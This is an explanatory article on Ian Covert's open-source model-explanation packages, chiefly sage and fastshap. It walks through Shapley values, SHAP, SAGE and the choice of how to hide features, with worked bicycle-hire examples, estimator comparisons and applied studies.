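# Ian Covert's open-source software for model explanation: sage, fastshap and related packages

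## The packages and the Shapley value behind most of them

Ian Covert is a machine-learning researcher who has published several related Python packages, most of which measure how much a model depends on each of its inputs. Covert studied for a PhD with Su-In Lee at the University of Washington, then did a postdoc at Stanford University and now works at OpenAI.

A feature is an input variable, such as a patient's age or one pixel of an image. A linear model has one coefficient per feature, which shows what that feature does. A neural network or a forest of decision trees is harder to interpret, because the same feature can matter a great deal for one patient and hardly at all for the next. Explaining such a model by its features means giving each feature a number for its influence. A local explanation gives these numbers for a single prediction, for example to show why the model flagged a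 particular patient, and a global explanation gives them for the model's behaviour over a whole dataset.

Most of Covert's explanation packages score features by hiding them from the model and recording what changes. Hiding one feature at a time, the obvious method, gives misleading scores when two features share information.

### Sharing the credit

Suppose a model predicts how many bicycles a hire scheme will rent out tomorrow, using temperature and season. Temperature alone cuts the model's error by 6 points, season alone cuts it by 4, and the two together cut it by 8. The combined cut is less than 10 points because warm days are mostly summer days, so the two features share some information. How much of the 8-point cut should we credit to temperature?

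Removing temperature lowers the gain from 8 to 4, and removing season lowers it from 8 to 6. Crediting each feature with the drop its removal causes gives temperature 4 and season 2, which leaves 2 of the 8 points unassigned. Crediting each feature with the gain it achieves alone gives temperature 6 and season 4, which counts the same 2 points twice.

Game theorists studied this problem long before machine learning researchers did. A cooperative game is a function v(S) that gives a score to every subset S of a group of players. Here the players are features, and the score is the fall in error when the model has only the features in S. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed lining the players up in every possible order, noting how much each one adds to the score when it joins, and averaging. Temperature adds 6 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, which averages to 5. Season adds 4 or 2, which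 averages to 3.

| Way of scoring | Temperature | Season | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one feature at a time | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Use each feature alone | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Shapley value | 5 | 3 | 8 |

For a set D of d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=0}^{d-1} \frac{1}{\binom{d-1}{k}} \sum_{S \not\ni i,\ |S|=k} \big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is what feature i adds to a set S of k other features. The weights in front of it come from the random order. Feature i is equally likely to arrive in any of the d places, which gives the 1/d. Once its place is fixed, every set of features that could fill the earlier places is equally likely, which gives the binomial coefficient. The values sum to v(D) − v(∅) because the gains along any one order add up to that amount. Shapley proved that no other rule has this property while also treating interchangeable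 players alike, giving nothing to a player who never adds anything, and, when two games are added together, giving each player the sum of their values in the two games.

Shapley values are hard to compute exactly because there are so many subsets of features. Twenty features have about a million subsets and thirty have about a billion, and scoring a single subset can take many runs of the model. Software therefore mostly estimates Shapley values from a sample of subsets, and a good part of Covert's work is about making these estimates faster.

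### The SHAP library

Most people who use Shapley values in machine learning first met them through SHAP, a Python library started by Scott Lundberg, who later co-wrote two of the papers behind Covert's packages. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source code, dates the repository to November 2016. Lundberg and Lee published the method in a 2017 paper. According to *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), the 2017 paper also showed that several earlier techniques were related to SHAP, including LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one prediction.

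A SHAP value is a feature's Shapley value for one prediction. The game v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. When no features are known, v(S) is the average output over a background dataset. The SHAP values add up to the difference between the actual prediction and this average.

The library has several ways of computing them. KernelSHAP works for any model. It runs the model on sampled subsets of features and fits a specially weighted linear regression to the results, and the regression coefficients are the estimates. It's slow because it can't use the model's internal structure. TreeSHAP is fast and exact but handles only decision trees and ensembles of them, such as XGBoost and LightGBM models. The library also has approximations for neural networks that are faster than KernelSHAP, and an exact formula for linear models with independent features.

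Much of SHAP's appeal is its plots. It can draw a waterfall chart of one prediction, showing how each feature moves the output up or down from the average, or a "beeswarm" with a dot for every feature of every sample. Its bar chart ranks features by their average absolute SHAP value. This ranking only measures how far each feature moves the output, although people often read it as a ranking of what makes the model accurate. A feature can move the output a long way in the wrong direction. Covert's sage package directly measures how much each feature contributes to accuracy.

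The project stalled for a while. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) list no releases between June 2022 and July 2023, when the maintainers merged a fork that users had been repairing on their own. In March 2024 the maintainers were still asking for more people to join them. Releases have been steady since then, including version 0.51 in March 2026 and 0.52 in May. The release candidate for SHAP 0.53 removed the library's dependence on Numba, a compiler for numerical Python code, and added support for a pre-release of Python 3.15. Version 0.54.1 came out on 16 October 2026.

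### Hiding a feature from a model

All of this requires running a model with some of its features missing, which most models can't do. A model that takes temperature and season as inputs needs a value for both, so if one is missing, the software has to fill it in, and how it does so can change the explanation completely.

The crudest filler is a default value such as zero or the average. The sage package's PyPI page, *SAGE*, describes this as fast but low in quality. Zero also isn't neutral. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, setting a pixel to zero makes it black, which is evidence that the digit isn't there.

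Marginal sampling replaces the hidden features with values from other rows of the dataset and averages the model's outputs. It chooses these values without regard to the features that are still visible, which causes problems when features are correlated. In the bicycle example, suppose half the days in the data are warm summer days and the other half are cold winter days. The model predicts 10 rentals for a warm summer day and 0 for a cold winter day. Training didn't determine its predictions for the other two combinations. Suppose it predicts 0 for a warm winter day and 50 for a cold summer day.

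For a warm summer day, the model predicts 10. The average prediction is 5, so the two SHAP values have to sum to 5. Keeping "summer" and sampling the temperature from the whole dataset makes half the samples freezing summer days, so v(season) = (10 + 50)/2 = 30. Keeping "warm" and sampling the season gives v(temperature) = (10 + 0)/2 = 5. The Shapley formula then gives season 15 and temperature −10, which would suggest that warm weather discourages cycling. Both values depend on the prediction of 50 for freezing summer days, which do not exist in the data.

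Conditional sampling draws only values consistent with the visible features, so the model's odd behaviour on freezing summer days no longer affects the result. If it's summer, then it's warm, so v(season) = 10. Likewise, v(temperature) = 10, and each feature gets 2.5.

Conditional sampling can, however, give credit to a feature the model ignores. If the model instead ignores the season and predicts 10 when it's warm and 0 when it's cold, the conditional method still gives each feature 2.5, because knowing that it's summer tells you that it's warm. Marginal sampling gives temperature 5 and season 0, which better describes what the model does with its inputs. Someone checking whether a lender's model uses a forbidden variable needs a method that gives unused variables zero. Covert and colleagues favor conditional sampling. They argue that it is the only way of averaging out features that agrees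 with the standard axioms of probability, and that it lets one read an explanation as a measure of the information each feature carries. That is a good argument when the question is about information, but it doesn't settle which method to use in the lender's case.

In practice, nobody knows the conditional distribution of real data with dozens of features, so the usual workaround is a surrogate model, a second model trained to imitate the first when some features are hidden. During training, the software blanks out random features and has the surrogate predict what the original model outputs for the complete row. If the training loss is squared error, the best possible prediction is the average of the original outputs over all rows that match the visible features, which is what conditional sampling would compute. According to PyPI, a surrogate can beat both default values and marginal sampling,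 but it requires training another model, typically a neural network. The surrogate's mistakes also end up in the explanation.

Developers can also train the original model with random features missing, so that it handles missing features without a second model to imitate it. They have to plan for this before training, so it doesn't help them explain a model that someone else has already built.

### Building a method from three choices

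Any such method involves three decisions. One is how to hide features, and *Explaining by Removing* is largely about the other two and how they combine. *Removal-based explanations* (Covert and Lee, 2022), from a course at Washington, introduces the idea by comparing two techniques that look unrelated. A permutation test, designed for random forests, shuffles one feature across the dataset and measures the loss of accuracy. Occlusion, designed for image networks, sets part of a picture to zero and measures the change in one prediction. Both techniques corrupt a feature and score it by the resulting change.

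The paper turns this into three choices:

1. how to remove features (zeros, marginal sampling, a surrogate and so on);
2. which behaviour of the model to measure, such as one prediction or the error over a dataset;
3. how to boil the results down to a number per feature or a short list of important features.

Covert and colleagues fit 26 existing methods into this scheme. KernelSHAP, for instance, uses marginal sampling and explains a single prediction with Shapley values. SAGE, the method in the sage package, also uses Shapley values, but it uses conditional sampling and explains the error over a dataset. The permutation test explains the dataset error too, but it uses marginal sampling and removes features one at a time. Because the options can be combined freely, the scheme also describes methods that nobody had tried, and Covert and colleagues build and compare more than 60 of them in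 the paper's experiments.

This is mostly useful for finding out why tools disagree. When two tools rank the same features differently, the cause may simply be that one of them replaces removed features with zeros.

The removal-explanations repository implements the scheme in a Python library, rexplain, which has one module for each choice. In the example on GitHub's *Removal-based explanations* page, one line sets up marginal sampling from 512 rows of data, the next defines the game for a single prediction, and a third computes the Shapley values. Users can change the method by changing one of those lines. Three example notebooks cover individual predictions on census data, the error on individual handwritten digits, and the error over a whole breast cancer dataset.

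The code reimplements existing methods without the approximations that make them fast in practice, and the README advises people who care about speed to stay with the original implementations of SHAP, LIME and SAGE. It also lacks image blurring and all methods that select a subset of features instead of scoring every one. It therefore suits people who want to understand or compare methods on a small problem, but not those with a large model.

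### The packages side by side

Sage is the clearest example of a finished tool among Covert's packages. It is on PyPI, the standard index of Python software, and automatically converts models from the common libraries. Ecosyste.ms lists both sage and SHAP under the permissive MIT licence. By the end of October 2024 it had counted 47 commits to sage, with the latest push on 28 October. The code for the SAGE paper's experiments is in a separate GitHub repository, *sage-experiments*, which Covert has frozen to one version of the method so that the published results stay reproducible. One of the repository's datasets, on breast cancer subtypes, is not easily accessible, and Covert asks anyone who wants to use it to get in touch.

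The others fall somewhere in between. According to its GitHub page, *Shapley Regression* is general-purpose code that estimates Shapley values for any cooperative game and stops automatically once the estimates converge. The repository has only five commits, so it looks more like a careful companion to a paper than a continuously developed product.

The table gives GitHub star counts as of 30 April 2026 for Covert's packages and as of 26 August for SHAP.

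| Package | Paper | What it does | How to get it | Stars and commits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sage | 2020 | Scores features by their contribution to a model's accuracy | `pip install sage-importance`, or GitHub | 286 stars |
| shapley-regression | 2021 | Estimates Shapley values by linear regression | GitHub | 73 stars, 5 commits |
| removal-explanations | 2021 | Builds explanation methods from three choices | Clone from GitHub, then `pip install .` | 4 commits |
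| fastshap | 2022 | Trains a network to output SHAP values directly | GitHub | 104 stars |
| Neural-GC | 2018 | Finds which time series help to predict which others | GitHub | 239 stars |
| dynamic-selection | 2023 | Chooses which feature to look up next | GitHub | 29 stars |
| sage-experiments | 2020 | Reproduces the experiments of the SAGE paper | GitHub | 2 commits |
| SHAP, for comparison | 2017 | Computes and plots SHAP values | `pip install shap`, or conda | about 25,700 stars |

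Stars measure attention more than use, but a gap of ninety to one between SHAP and sage is unlikely to be noise. SHAP's advantages include a head start of more than three years, its plots, and many volunteers who fix it whenever a new version of Python or XGBoost breaks something. Ecosyste.ms counted four people who had ever committed code to sage.

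## The sage package: which features a model's accuracy depends on

The sage package computes SAGE values (short for Shapley additive global importance), which divide a model's accuracy among its features. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, define them as the Shapley values of this game:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\varnothing, Y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)\big]$$

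Y is the correct answer and ℓ is the loss, a penalty for wrong predictions such as the squared error. The prediction f_S uses only the features in S and averages over the possible values of the others. With no features, it is the model's average prediction, f_∅. So v(S) is the loss of f_∅ minus the loss of f_S. The SAGE values add up to the full model's improvement over always predicting the average.

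Suppose a bicycle-hire model predicts 3 rentals above average on warm days and 3 below on cold days, then adds 2 if it's dry and subtracts 2 if it's wet. The four combinations of temperature and rain are equally common, and the predictions are exactly right. Predicting the average every day gives a mean squared error of 13. Knowing the temperature cuts this to 4, knowing whether it's dry cuts it to 9, and knowing both cuts it to 0. Temperature's SAGE value is therefore 9 and rain's is 4.

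Suppose a software update swaps the codes for wet and dry. The model's output still changes by 3 for temperature and by 2 for rain, so the mean absolute SHAP values, the SHAP library's usual global summary, stay at 3 and 2. But the predictions are now off by 4 every day, which gives a mean squared error of 16, worse than predicting the average. Rain's SAGE value drops from 4 to −12, while temperature's stays at 9. A negative SAGE value means the model would do better on average without the feature.

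### What happens in a run

A basic run takes three lines of Python. The first sets up an imputer, the object that fills in hidden features, usually with values from a few hundred background rows. The second chooses an estimator and a loss, and the third passes in the data along with the correct answers. The standard estimator then repeats this loop:

1. Draw one data point at random and put the features in a random order.
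2. Hide all the features and record the loss of the average prediction.
3. Reveal the first feature, fill in the others from the background rows, average the model's outputs over those rows, and compute the loss of that average.
4. Credit the first feature with the fall in loss, or with a negative amount if the loss rose.
5. Reveal the next feature, and continue until all of them are visible.

A feature's SAGE value is its average credit over all the repetitions. Each repetition takes many model evaluations. Covert and colleagues used 512 background rows for their bicycle data, which has 12 features, so one repetition took about 6,000 evaluations.

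The run stops when the least certain estimate is precise enough compared with the spread of the values:

$$\max_i \frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{n}} < t\,\big(\max_i \hat\phi_i - \min_i \hat\phi_i\big)$$

The left side is the largest standard error after n passes, and t is a fraction that the user can set; the paper gives 0.01 as an example. With that value, if the estimates range from 0 to 0.5, the target standard error is 0.005. If the largest error is still 0.02 after 1,000 passes, it must fall by a factor of 4. Errors shrink with the square root of n, so this takes 16 times as many passes, or about 16,000 in total. At 6,000 evaluations per pass, that is nearly 100 million evaluations. The package makes a similar projection to show the remaining time in a progress bar.

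Because the target depends on the range, a single dominant feature makes it looser for all the others. In the example, the run could stop with errors of 0.005 on two minor features whose values are 0.004 and 0.007, which is too imprecise to tell which of the two matters more. Ranking the minor features reliably requires a smaller t.

### Other estimators, groups and missing labels

The loop above is permutation sampling, which PyPI recommends as a starting point. The package has three alternatives:

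- **KernelSAGE** fits a weighted regression to sampled feature subsets, much as KernelSHAP does. It may converge a bit faster, and it spreads the uncertainty more evenly, whereas permutation sampling is least certain about the most important features.
- **Iterated sampling** handles one feature at a time, so it can finish quickly with features whose contribution hardly varies. The confidence intervals can come out wider.
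- **Sign estimation** runs only until it's clear whether each feature helps or hurts.

All but the last should give the same values if they run for long enough, and one of the package's example notebooks checks this.

Users can also hide features in groups. Dividing a 784-pixel image into blocks of 4 by 4 pixels leaves 49 groups to evaluate instead of 784 separate pixels, so the estimates should converge sooner. Grouping also makes sense for related columns, such as several measurements of the same organ.

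If the user supplies no correct answers, sage computes Shapley Effects instead. These measure how strongly each feature affects the model's output, whether or not it is right. For a numerical output with squared error, the game's value for a set of features S becomes the variance of f_S, which is the part of the output's variation that those features account for. In the bicycle example, the Shapley Effects are 9 for temperature and 4 for rain both before and after the swap, so the user can't detect the error in the data from them.

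Papers do not use these names consistently. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) studies what it calls conditional SAGE importance, but its game compares the restricted prediction with the model's full prediction, not with the correct answer. The package's name for this quantity is Shapley Effects.

### How SAGE did in its authors' tests

If SAGE values measure predictive power, the sum of a few features' values should indicate how well a model can do with only those features. Covert and colleagues tested this on five datasets: a Portuguese bank's marketing calls, bicycle hire, German credit records, breast cancer subtypes, and handwritten digits. They drew 5,000 random feature subsets for each dataset (1,500 for the digits), trained a new model on each subset, and correlated the models' performance with the summed SAGE values. They did the same for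 simpler ways of scoring features.

| Method | Bank | Bicycles | Credit | Breast cancer | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 0.9937 | 0.9815 | 0.9565 | 0.8611 | 0.4868 |
| Permutation test (shuffle one feature) | 0.9918 | 0.9798 | 0.9571 | 0.8581 | 0.4855 |
| Models trained on one feature each | 0.9666 | 0.9587 | 0.9542 | 0.8718 | 0.4865 |
| Ablation (retrain without one feature) | 0.9779 | 0.9651 | 0.2621 | −0.0371 | −0.4536 |

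SAGE ranked first on three of the five datasets, by very small margins. The permutation test needs much less computation, its correlation is never more than 0.003 below SAGE's, and the published correlations have no error margins. On this evidence, someone who only wants a rough ranking of features gains little from SAGE's extra computation. Ablation clearly performed worst, because removing one pixel and retraining changes almost nothing when the neighbouring pixels contain the same information.

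Covert and colleagues also left the mean absolute SHAP value, the most obvious alternative to SAGE, out of their comparison. The case for preferring SAGE to SHAP's bar chart therefore rests on what the two quantities mean, not on this experiment.

They also retrained digit models on only the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked pixels. SAGE was the best method for finding useful pixels, and the one-feature models were the best for finding useless ones. However, SAGE is not a reliable general tool for choosing features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, who showed that the Shapley axioms do not guarantee a good selection.

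Keeping the features with the highest SAGE values may not give the most accurate model when some features are duplicates. Suppose a dataset records temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. Using either column or both cuts the model's error by 8, and adding rain always cuts it by 3. SAGE splits the credit for temperature equally, so each temperature column gets 4 and ranks above rain. Keeping the top two features therefore cuts the error by 8, while keeping one temperature column and rain would cut it by 11.

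On the breast cancer data, SAGE gave the top rank to BCL11A, a gene with a known link to an aggressive form of the disease, and put BRCA1 and BRCA2 near the top. This is reassuring, but the search was much easier than one through the whole genome, because the researchers had chosen just 50 genes, some for their known links to breast cancer and the rest at random.

The corrupted-column test is better evidence for SAGE. Covert and colleagues took a working model of the bank data and changed how one column of the test data was encoded. One version moved every month forward by one, and two others recorded call length in seconds or hours instead of minutes. The model's accuracy fell each time, and comparing the SAGE values with those from clean validation data showed which column had changed. The value for month, for instance, was much lower. A company could monitor a deployed model this way,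 but only once it knew the correct answers for the new data.

The last test compared speed. SAGE values equal the average, over the dataset, of SHAP values computed for the loss instead of the output, so one could also get them by explaining every data point separately and averaging. Covert and colleagues found that this approach needed 100 to 10,000 times as many model evaluations. Part of the gap arose because they ran each separate explanation until it converged, even though only the average mattered. They acknowledge that a looser convergence criterion would have narrowed the gap. But explanations stopped that early would be useless individually, and sage is already efficient because it does only a little computation on each of many data points.

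### The definition and the default differ

The paper defines SAGE by conditional sampling, but its experiments and the documentation's basic example use marginal sampling. This changes the cooperative game, so the results are Shapley values for a different game from the one the paper defines.

Covert and colleagues compare conditional and marginal sampling in a supplement. Two perfectly correlated features always get equal SAGE values with conditional sampling, but may get different ones with marginal sampling. If the model is the best possible classifier and the loss is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for predicted probabilities, a feature's conditional SAGE value is an average of conditional mutual information, meaning how much learning the feature reduces uncertainty about the answer, given what is already known. This interpretation doesn't hold with marginal sampling. Covert and colleagues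 call marginal sampling's unrealistic combinations of feature values "an undesirable property" and encourage work that would make the method unnecessary.

Marginal sampling gives a value of zero to features the model ignores, as the lender's check requires, but a model that passes can still be unfair. Covert and colleagues point out that race can get a value of zero even if the model depends on zip code, which is closely tied to race.

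Critics object that the conditional version credits features the model doesn't use. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) argues that removing such features wouldn't hurt the model at all, and that so many features get a nonzero value that the list of "important" ones is too long to be useful.

Users who want to know which features carry information can replace the marginal imputer with a surrogate model, as the package's credit notebook does.

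### SAGE in R

R users can get both versions from xplainfi, a package that reimplements SAGE alongside several other measures of feature importance. It includes several methods for conditional sampling (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, *xplainfi*, 2026). The quickest assumes that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution, and a slower one uses a type of random forest that handles a mix of numeric and categorical features. Version 1.2.0 came out in July 2026, according to the package's page on CRAN, the R package archive (Burk, *xplainfi*, 2026).

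Burk and colleagues compared xplainfi with two Python packages, sage and fippy. On simulated data with two correlated features, all three broadly agreed on marginal SAGE, though sage's scores varied slightly more between repetitions. On the bicycle data, xplainfi and fippy agreed with each other, while sage gave a different pattern. Burk and colleagues don't explain this difference. They attribute a discrepancy in the conditional scores to how the packages sample hidden features, but that can't account for a difference in the marginal scores. They ran sage with its kernel estimator and the other two packages with permutation sampling, so the estimator is one possible cause. The estimators are supposed to converge to the same values, so the difference should be investigated. Until then, it would be sensible to check a KernelSAGE result against the permutation estimator.

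The speed test used a linear model, 5,000 samples and 5, 10 or 20 features. Overall, xplainfi was at least as fast as the other packages. Sage ran faster with more features, which Burk and colleagues attribute to the kernel estimator converging sooner. Because xplainfi and fippy ran for a fixed number of permutations, the timings don't show how long those two packages take to match sage's precision.

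Sage draws confidence intervals around its values, and one of its notebooks checks that they match the variation between repeated runs. In their package, Burk and colleagues use the same variances to decide when to stop but don't offer them for statistical inference, because nobody has established how often such intervals contain the true value. The intervals describe one fixed model, so they don't include how much the values would change if someone retrained it on a new sample.

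That omission can matter greatly. Burk and colleagues follow a 2024 guide by Ewald and colleagues, *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, in distinguishing between explaining one trained model, explaining what a learning algorithm tends to produce, and explaining the process behind the data. Sage explains one trained model. Xplainfi can also retrain the model on many splits of the data and average the results, which helps explain what the algorithm tends to produce. For explaining the process behind the data, *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that the main source of error in SAGE estimates is the gap between the model and the best possible predictor. More sampling narrows the intervals but doesn't reduce this error.

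### What researchers have used it for

In *Predicting post-stroke functional outcome using explainable machine learning and integrated data* (2026), Olsson, Stanne and colleagues used sage to study recovery in 506 Swedish stroke patients. They trained four kinds of model to predict from 144 clinical details and blood measurements which patients would be doing badly after three months. They chose SAGE over SHAP because SHAP does not show whether an influential feature makes the predictions better or worse. They trained a new model for each of 50 test sets, computed the SAGE values on each set, and averaged them so that the results would not depend on one trained model.

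Stroke severity ranked first in all four models. Brain-derived tau, a blood marker of damage to nerve cells, came next, followed by several proteins related to inflammation with much smaller shares. The filter that Olsson and colleagues applied before training removed age, which earlier studies had found important. They attributed this to the study's age limit of 69; any such ranking depends on who is in the data. They had no independent group of patients to confirm the results, and recruitment ended in 2003, before treatments that reopen blocked arteries became routine.

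They suggest combining SAGE with SHAP in future work. The protocol for *Secondary Prevention of AFAIS*, a study of recurrence after stroke, includes a plan to do this, using mean absolute SHAP values to identify which features move the models' outputs and SAGE values to identify which features improve their performance.

Kropiunig and Sørensen (2025), in *Gaining Brain Insights by Tapping into the Black Box*, applied sage to brain scans from 39,625 people in the UK Biobank, a large British health database. Their models used 179 measurements of brain structure, such as the volume or thickness of a region, to predict age and fluid intelligence. They found that, for the age model, 50 background rows gave feature rankings as stable as 1,000 rows did, with a twentieth of the computation. Trying 50 rows on other data takes little computation, so it is worth doing before starting a long run.

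The age model explained 58% of the variance in the test set, but the intelligence model explained only 6%. Kropiunig and Sørensen advise caution in interpreting models this weak. SAGE values divide a model's accuracy among its features, and 6% spread over 179 features leaves very little for each.

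## shapley-regression and fastshap: faster explanations of single predictions

Someone explaining a single prediction has to estimate its Shapley values from that prediction alone. Covert's shapley-regression package reduces the number of model evaluations needed for the estimate, and fastshap trains a neural network to output the values directly. Both build on the regression used in KernelSHAP.

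### Shapley values as a regression

KernelSHAP looks for the additive function that best imitates the game v(S). An additive function gives each feature i a fixed number β_i and scores a set by adding up its members' numbers. The fit minimises

$$\sum_{0<|S|<d} \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}\Big(v(\varnothing)+\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i - v(S)\Big)^2$$

subject to the β_i adding up to v(D) − v(∅). The fraction is called the Shapley kernel, and it gives the most weight to very small and very large sets. With ten features, a set of one or nine features weighs 70 times as much as a set of five. With these weights and this constraint, the best-fitting β_i are exactly the Shapley values.

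In the first bicycle example, temperature alone cut the error by 6, season alone by 4, and both together by 8. The two single-feature sets have equal weight, so the fit minimises (β₁ − 6)² + (β₂ − 4)² with β₁ + β₂ = 8. This gives 5 for temperature and 3 for season, the same as averaging over the two orders in which the features can be added.

An exact fit needs v(S) for every subset. KernelSHAP instead draws subsets at random, with probabilities proportional to the kernel, and fits the regression to those.

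### What shapley-regression adds

When Covert and Lee studied this estimator in *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020), nobody knew whether it was biased or how many subsets it needed, and it didn't provide error bars.

Covert and Lee first built a provably unbiased version of KernelSHAP. The regression's solution depends on two averages: how often each pair of features appears in the same subset, and how v(S) varies with the features present. KernelSHAP estimates both from its sample. The first average doesn't depend on the model, so Covert and Lee calculate it exactly and estimate only the second.

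Using the exact value makes the estimates much worse. If the game is additive, for example, KernelSHAP recovers the right values once it has enough different subsets, even if the sample is unbalanced, because the regression fits every point perfectly. The unbiased version assumes that each pair of features appeared in the sample exactly as often as theory predicts, so any imbalance causes errors in its estimates.

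KernelSHAP's bias hardly matters, since almost all of its error in 250 runs on one census prediction was random variation. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, pointed out that KernelSHAP can't strictly be called unbiased, because a sample may by chance contain too few distinct subsets to give a unique answer. They also proved that its error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, as Covert and Lee had conjectured.

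The more useful change was paired sampling, in which the software evaluates each subset it draws and also the subset's complement, the set of all the other features. Covert and Lee explained 100 predictions on each of four datasets and compared how many samples each estimator needed to reach the same accuracy. The table gives these numbers relative to paired KernelSHAP.

| Estimator | Census income | Bank marketing | German credit | Breast cancer |
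|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, paired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| KernelSHAP, unpaired | 12.74 | 7.41 | 13.74 | 2.49 |
| Unbiased version, paired | 128.60 | 90.61 | 422.17 | 40.44 |
| Unbiased version, unpaired | 380.63 | 176.45 | 17,437.44 | 90.40 |

Pairing made KernelSHAP about nine times faster on average than a baseline that draws every subset independently. Olsen and Jullum (2024), in *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP*, examined the code of SHAP 0.46.0 and found that it already pairs subsets, except those containing exactly half the features. They couldn't tell whether the exception was deliberate. A user who switches from that version to shapley-regression should therefore not expect a ninefold gain.

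The library also includes all the smallest and largest subsets when they fit within the limit on the number of subsets. With ten features and a limit of 100 subsets, it includes all 20 subsets of one or nine features and samples the other 80.

Shapley-regression also provides confidence intervals. Covert and Lee had no variance formula for the original KernelSHAP, so they compute separate estimates from small batches of subsets and measure how much these vary. If estimates from batches of 100 have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard deviation for an estimate from 10,000 subsets should be about 0.02. The package uses these standard deviations to apply the same stopping rule as sage and to forecast how many samples it will need. In tests, the forecasts tended to be too high early in a run and became more accurate as it went on.

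### Pairing in other software

The R package kernelshap cites Covert and Lee's paper as its basis. Another R package, shapr, refines the sampling further. KernelSHAP normally weights each distinct subset by how many times it was drawn, which adds noise. Olsen and Jullum replace this count with its expected value, given that the subset was drawn at least once.

They combined this with consistent pairing and tested it on simulated data with 10 and 20 features and on wine data with 11. The combined method needed 5% to 50% fewer subsets than the SHAP library's method to reach the same accuracy. Using fewer subsets matters most with conditional sampling, where estimating even one v(S) can take a lot of computation. Their main strategies are available in shapr 1.0.4.

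### Why pairing works so well

Covert and Lee proved that pairing reduces the variance of the unbiased estimator if the game meets a certain condition. They had only experimental evidence for the original KernelSHAP. Researchers explained the effect more fully in 2025 and 2026.

Each pair measures how much adding a set S to the empty set raises the score and how much removing S from the full set lowers it. Paired KernelSHAP in effect fits its additive function to the average of these two measurements.

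Suppose two features add a bonus of 4 to the score, but only when both are present. The bonus should contribute 2 to each feature's Shapley value. If a set contains just one of the two features, adding it to the empty set gains none of the bonus and removing it from the full set loses all of it, so the average change is 2. If a set contains both, both changes are 4, so the average is 4. An additive function that assigns 2 to each feature would give the same averages, so the regression fits them perfectly and the choice of subsets introduces no error.

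The trick fails for a bonus that needs three features. If the bonus is 6, each feature should get 2, so a set with one of the three should score 2 and a set with two should score 4. The average is 3 in both cases, so the regression can no longer fit every point, and its answer depends on which subsets were sampled.

Mayer and Wüthrich proved more generally that paired KernelSHAP is exact if no interaction involves more than two features, provided the sampled subsets are varied enough to determine the solution. For 30 features, 29 suitable subsets and their complements are enough. With the empty and full sets, that makes 60 evaluations, compared with about a billion for evaluating every subset.

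Few real models are that simple. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) proved in *PolySHAP* that, for any game, paired KernelSHAP gives the same Shapley values as a larger regression that adds a term for every pair of features, if both use the same samples and there are enough to fit the larger regression. With 30 features, KernelSHAP avoids fitting 435 extra terms. Only interactions among three or more features can then cause sampling error.

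PolySHAP takes the next step of adding terms for three features at a time. Fumagalli and colleagues tested it on 15 games with 8 to 101 features. Three-feature terms made the estimates more accurate than paired KernelSHAP's, but the gains were modest with 60 or more features because only a few of the possible terms fit within the evaluation budget.

Permutation sampling can also be paired, by following a random order of the features forwards and then backwards. One such pass is also exact when interactions involve at most two features. It has a further advantage when the game splits into separate parts. In a five-feature example by Mayer and Wüthrich, two features interacted only with each other, and a single pass got both values exactly right. KernelSHAP gave the first as −0.859 instead of −0.815, even after 100 paired samples. But the pass was far off for the other three features, giving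 one of them 1.48 instead of 0.60. In a ten-feature example where all the features interacted, paired KernelSHAP was more precise for the same number of evaluations.

### fastshap: learning to explain

Even with efficient sampling, KernelSHAP has to start over for each prediction. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by amortization, which means training a network once to predict results that would otherwise each need a separate computation. Covert is one of the paper's three joint first authors. His fastshap repository contains the PyTorch version, and Neil Jethani's contains a TensorFlow version. Brandon Greenwell's R package, also called fastshap, is unrelated.

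The method needs the model to be explained and two further models:

1. Train a surrogate of the model, which gives v(S) in one prediction, without averaging over background rows.
2. Set up an explainer network that takes an input and outputs one value per feature for each class.
3. Draw a random input, a class and a subset S, with S drawn according to the Shapley kernel.
4. Add up the explainer's values for the features in S and compare the total with v(S) − v(∅). The squared difference is the loss.
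5. Adjust the explainer to reduce the loss, and repeat with new inputs and subsets.

For any single input, FastSHAP's training objective is the same regression that KernelSHAP solves. The explainer network learns to solve it for all inputs at once, and training on one input helps with similar ones. Training doesn't require correct Shapley values. In theory, a flexible enough network with enough data and perfect training would output the exact values, as long as its outputs have the right sum.

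A correction makes the explainer's values add up to the right total. If the explainer gives three features 2, 1 and 0, but the values should add up to 6, the correction adds 1 to each, giving 3, 2 and 1. Jethani and colleagues prove that this never increases the overall distance from the true values. The correction helps most when it is also used during training. On the census data, it cut the average distance from 0.050 to 0.023 when used this way, and to 0.041 when applied only after training.

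### How accurate it is

On tabular data, Jethani and colleagues compared FastSHAP's values with those from KernelSHAP run to convergence. FastSHAP needs one pass through its network. To match its accuracy on the census (12 features), news (60 features) and bankruptcy (96 features) datasets, ordinary KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model evaluations, paired KernelSHAP needed 250 to 1,000, and permutation sampling with reversed orders needed 200 to 500.

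These figures exclude training time, which the paper doesn't report for tabular data. A 12-feature model has only 4,096 subsets, so computing exact Shapley values for a prediction takes 4,096 evaluations of a surrogate. Training an explainer for such a model only makes sense if there are a great many predictions to explain. KernelSHAP also becomes more accurate the longer it runs, while a trained explainer's accuracy is fixed.

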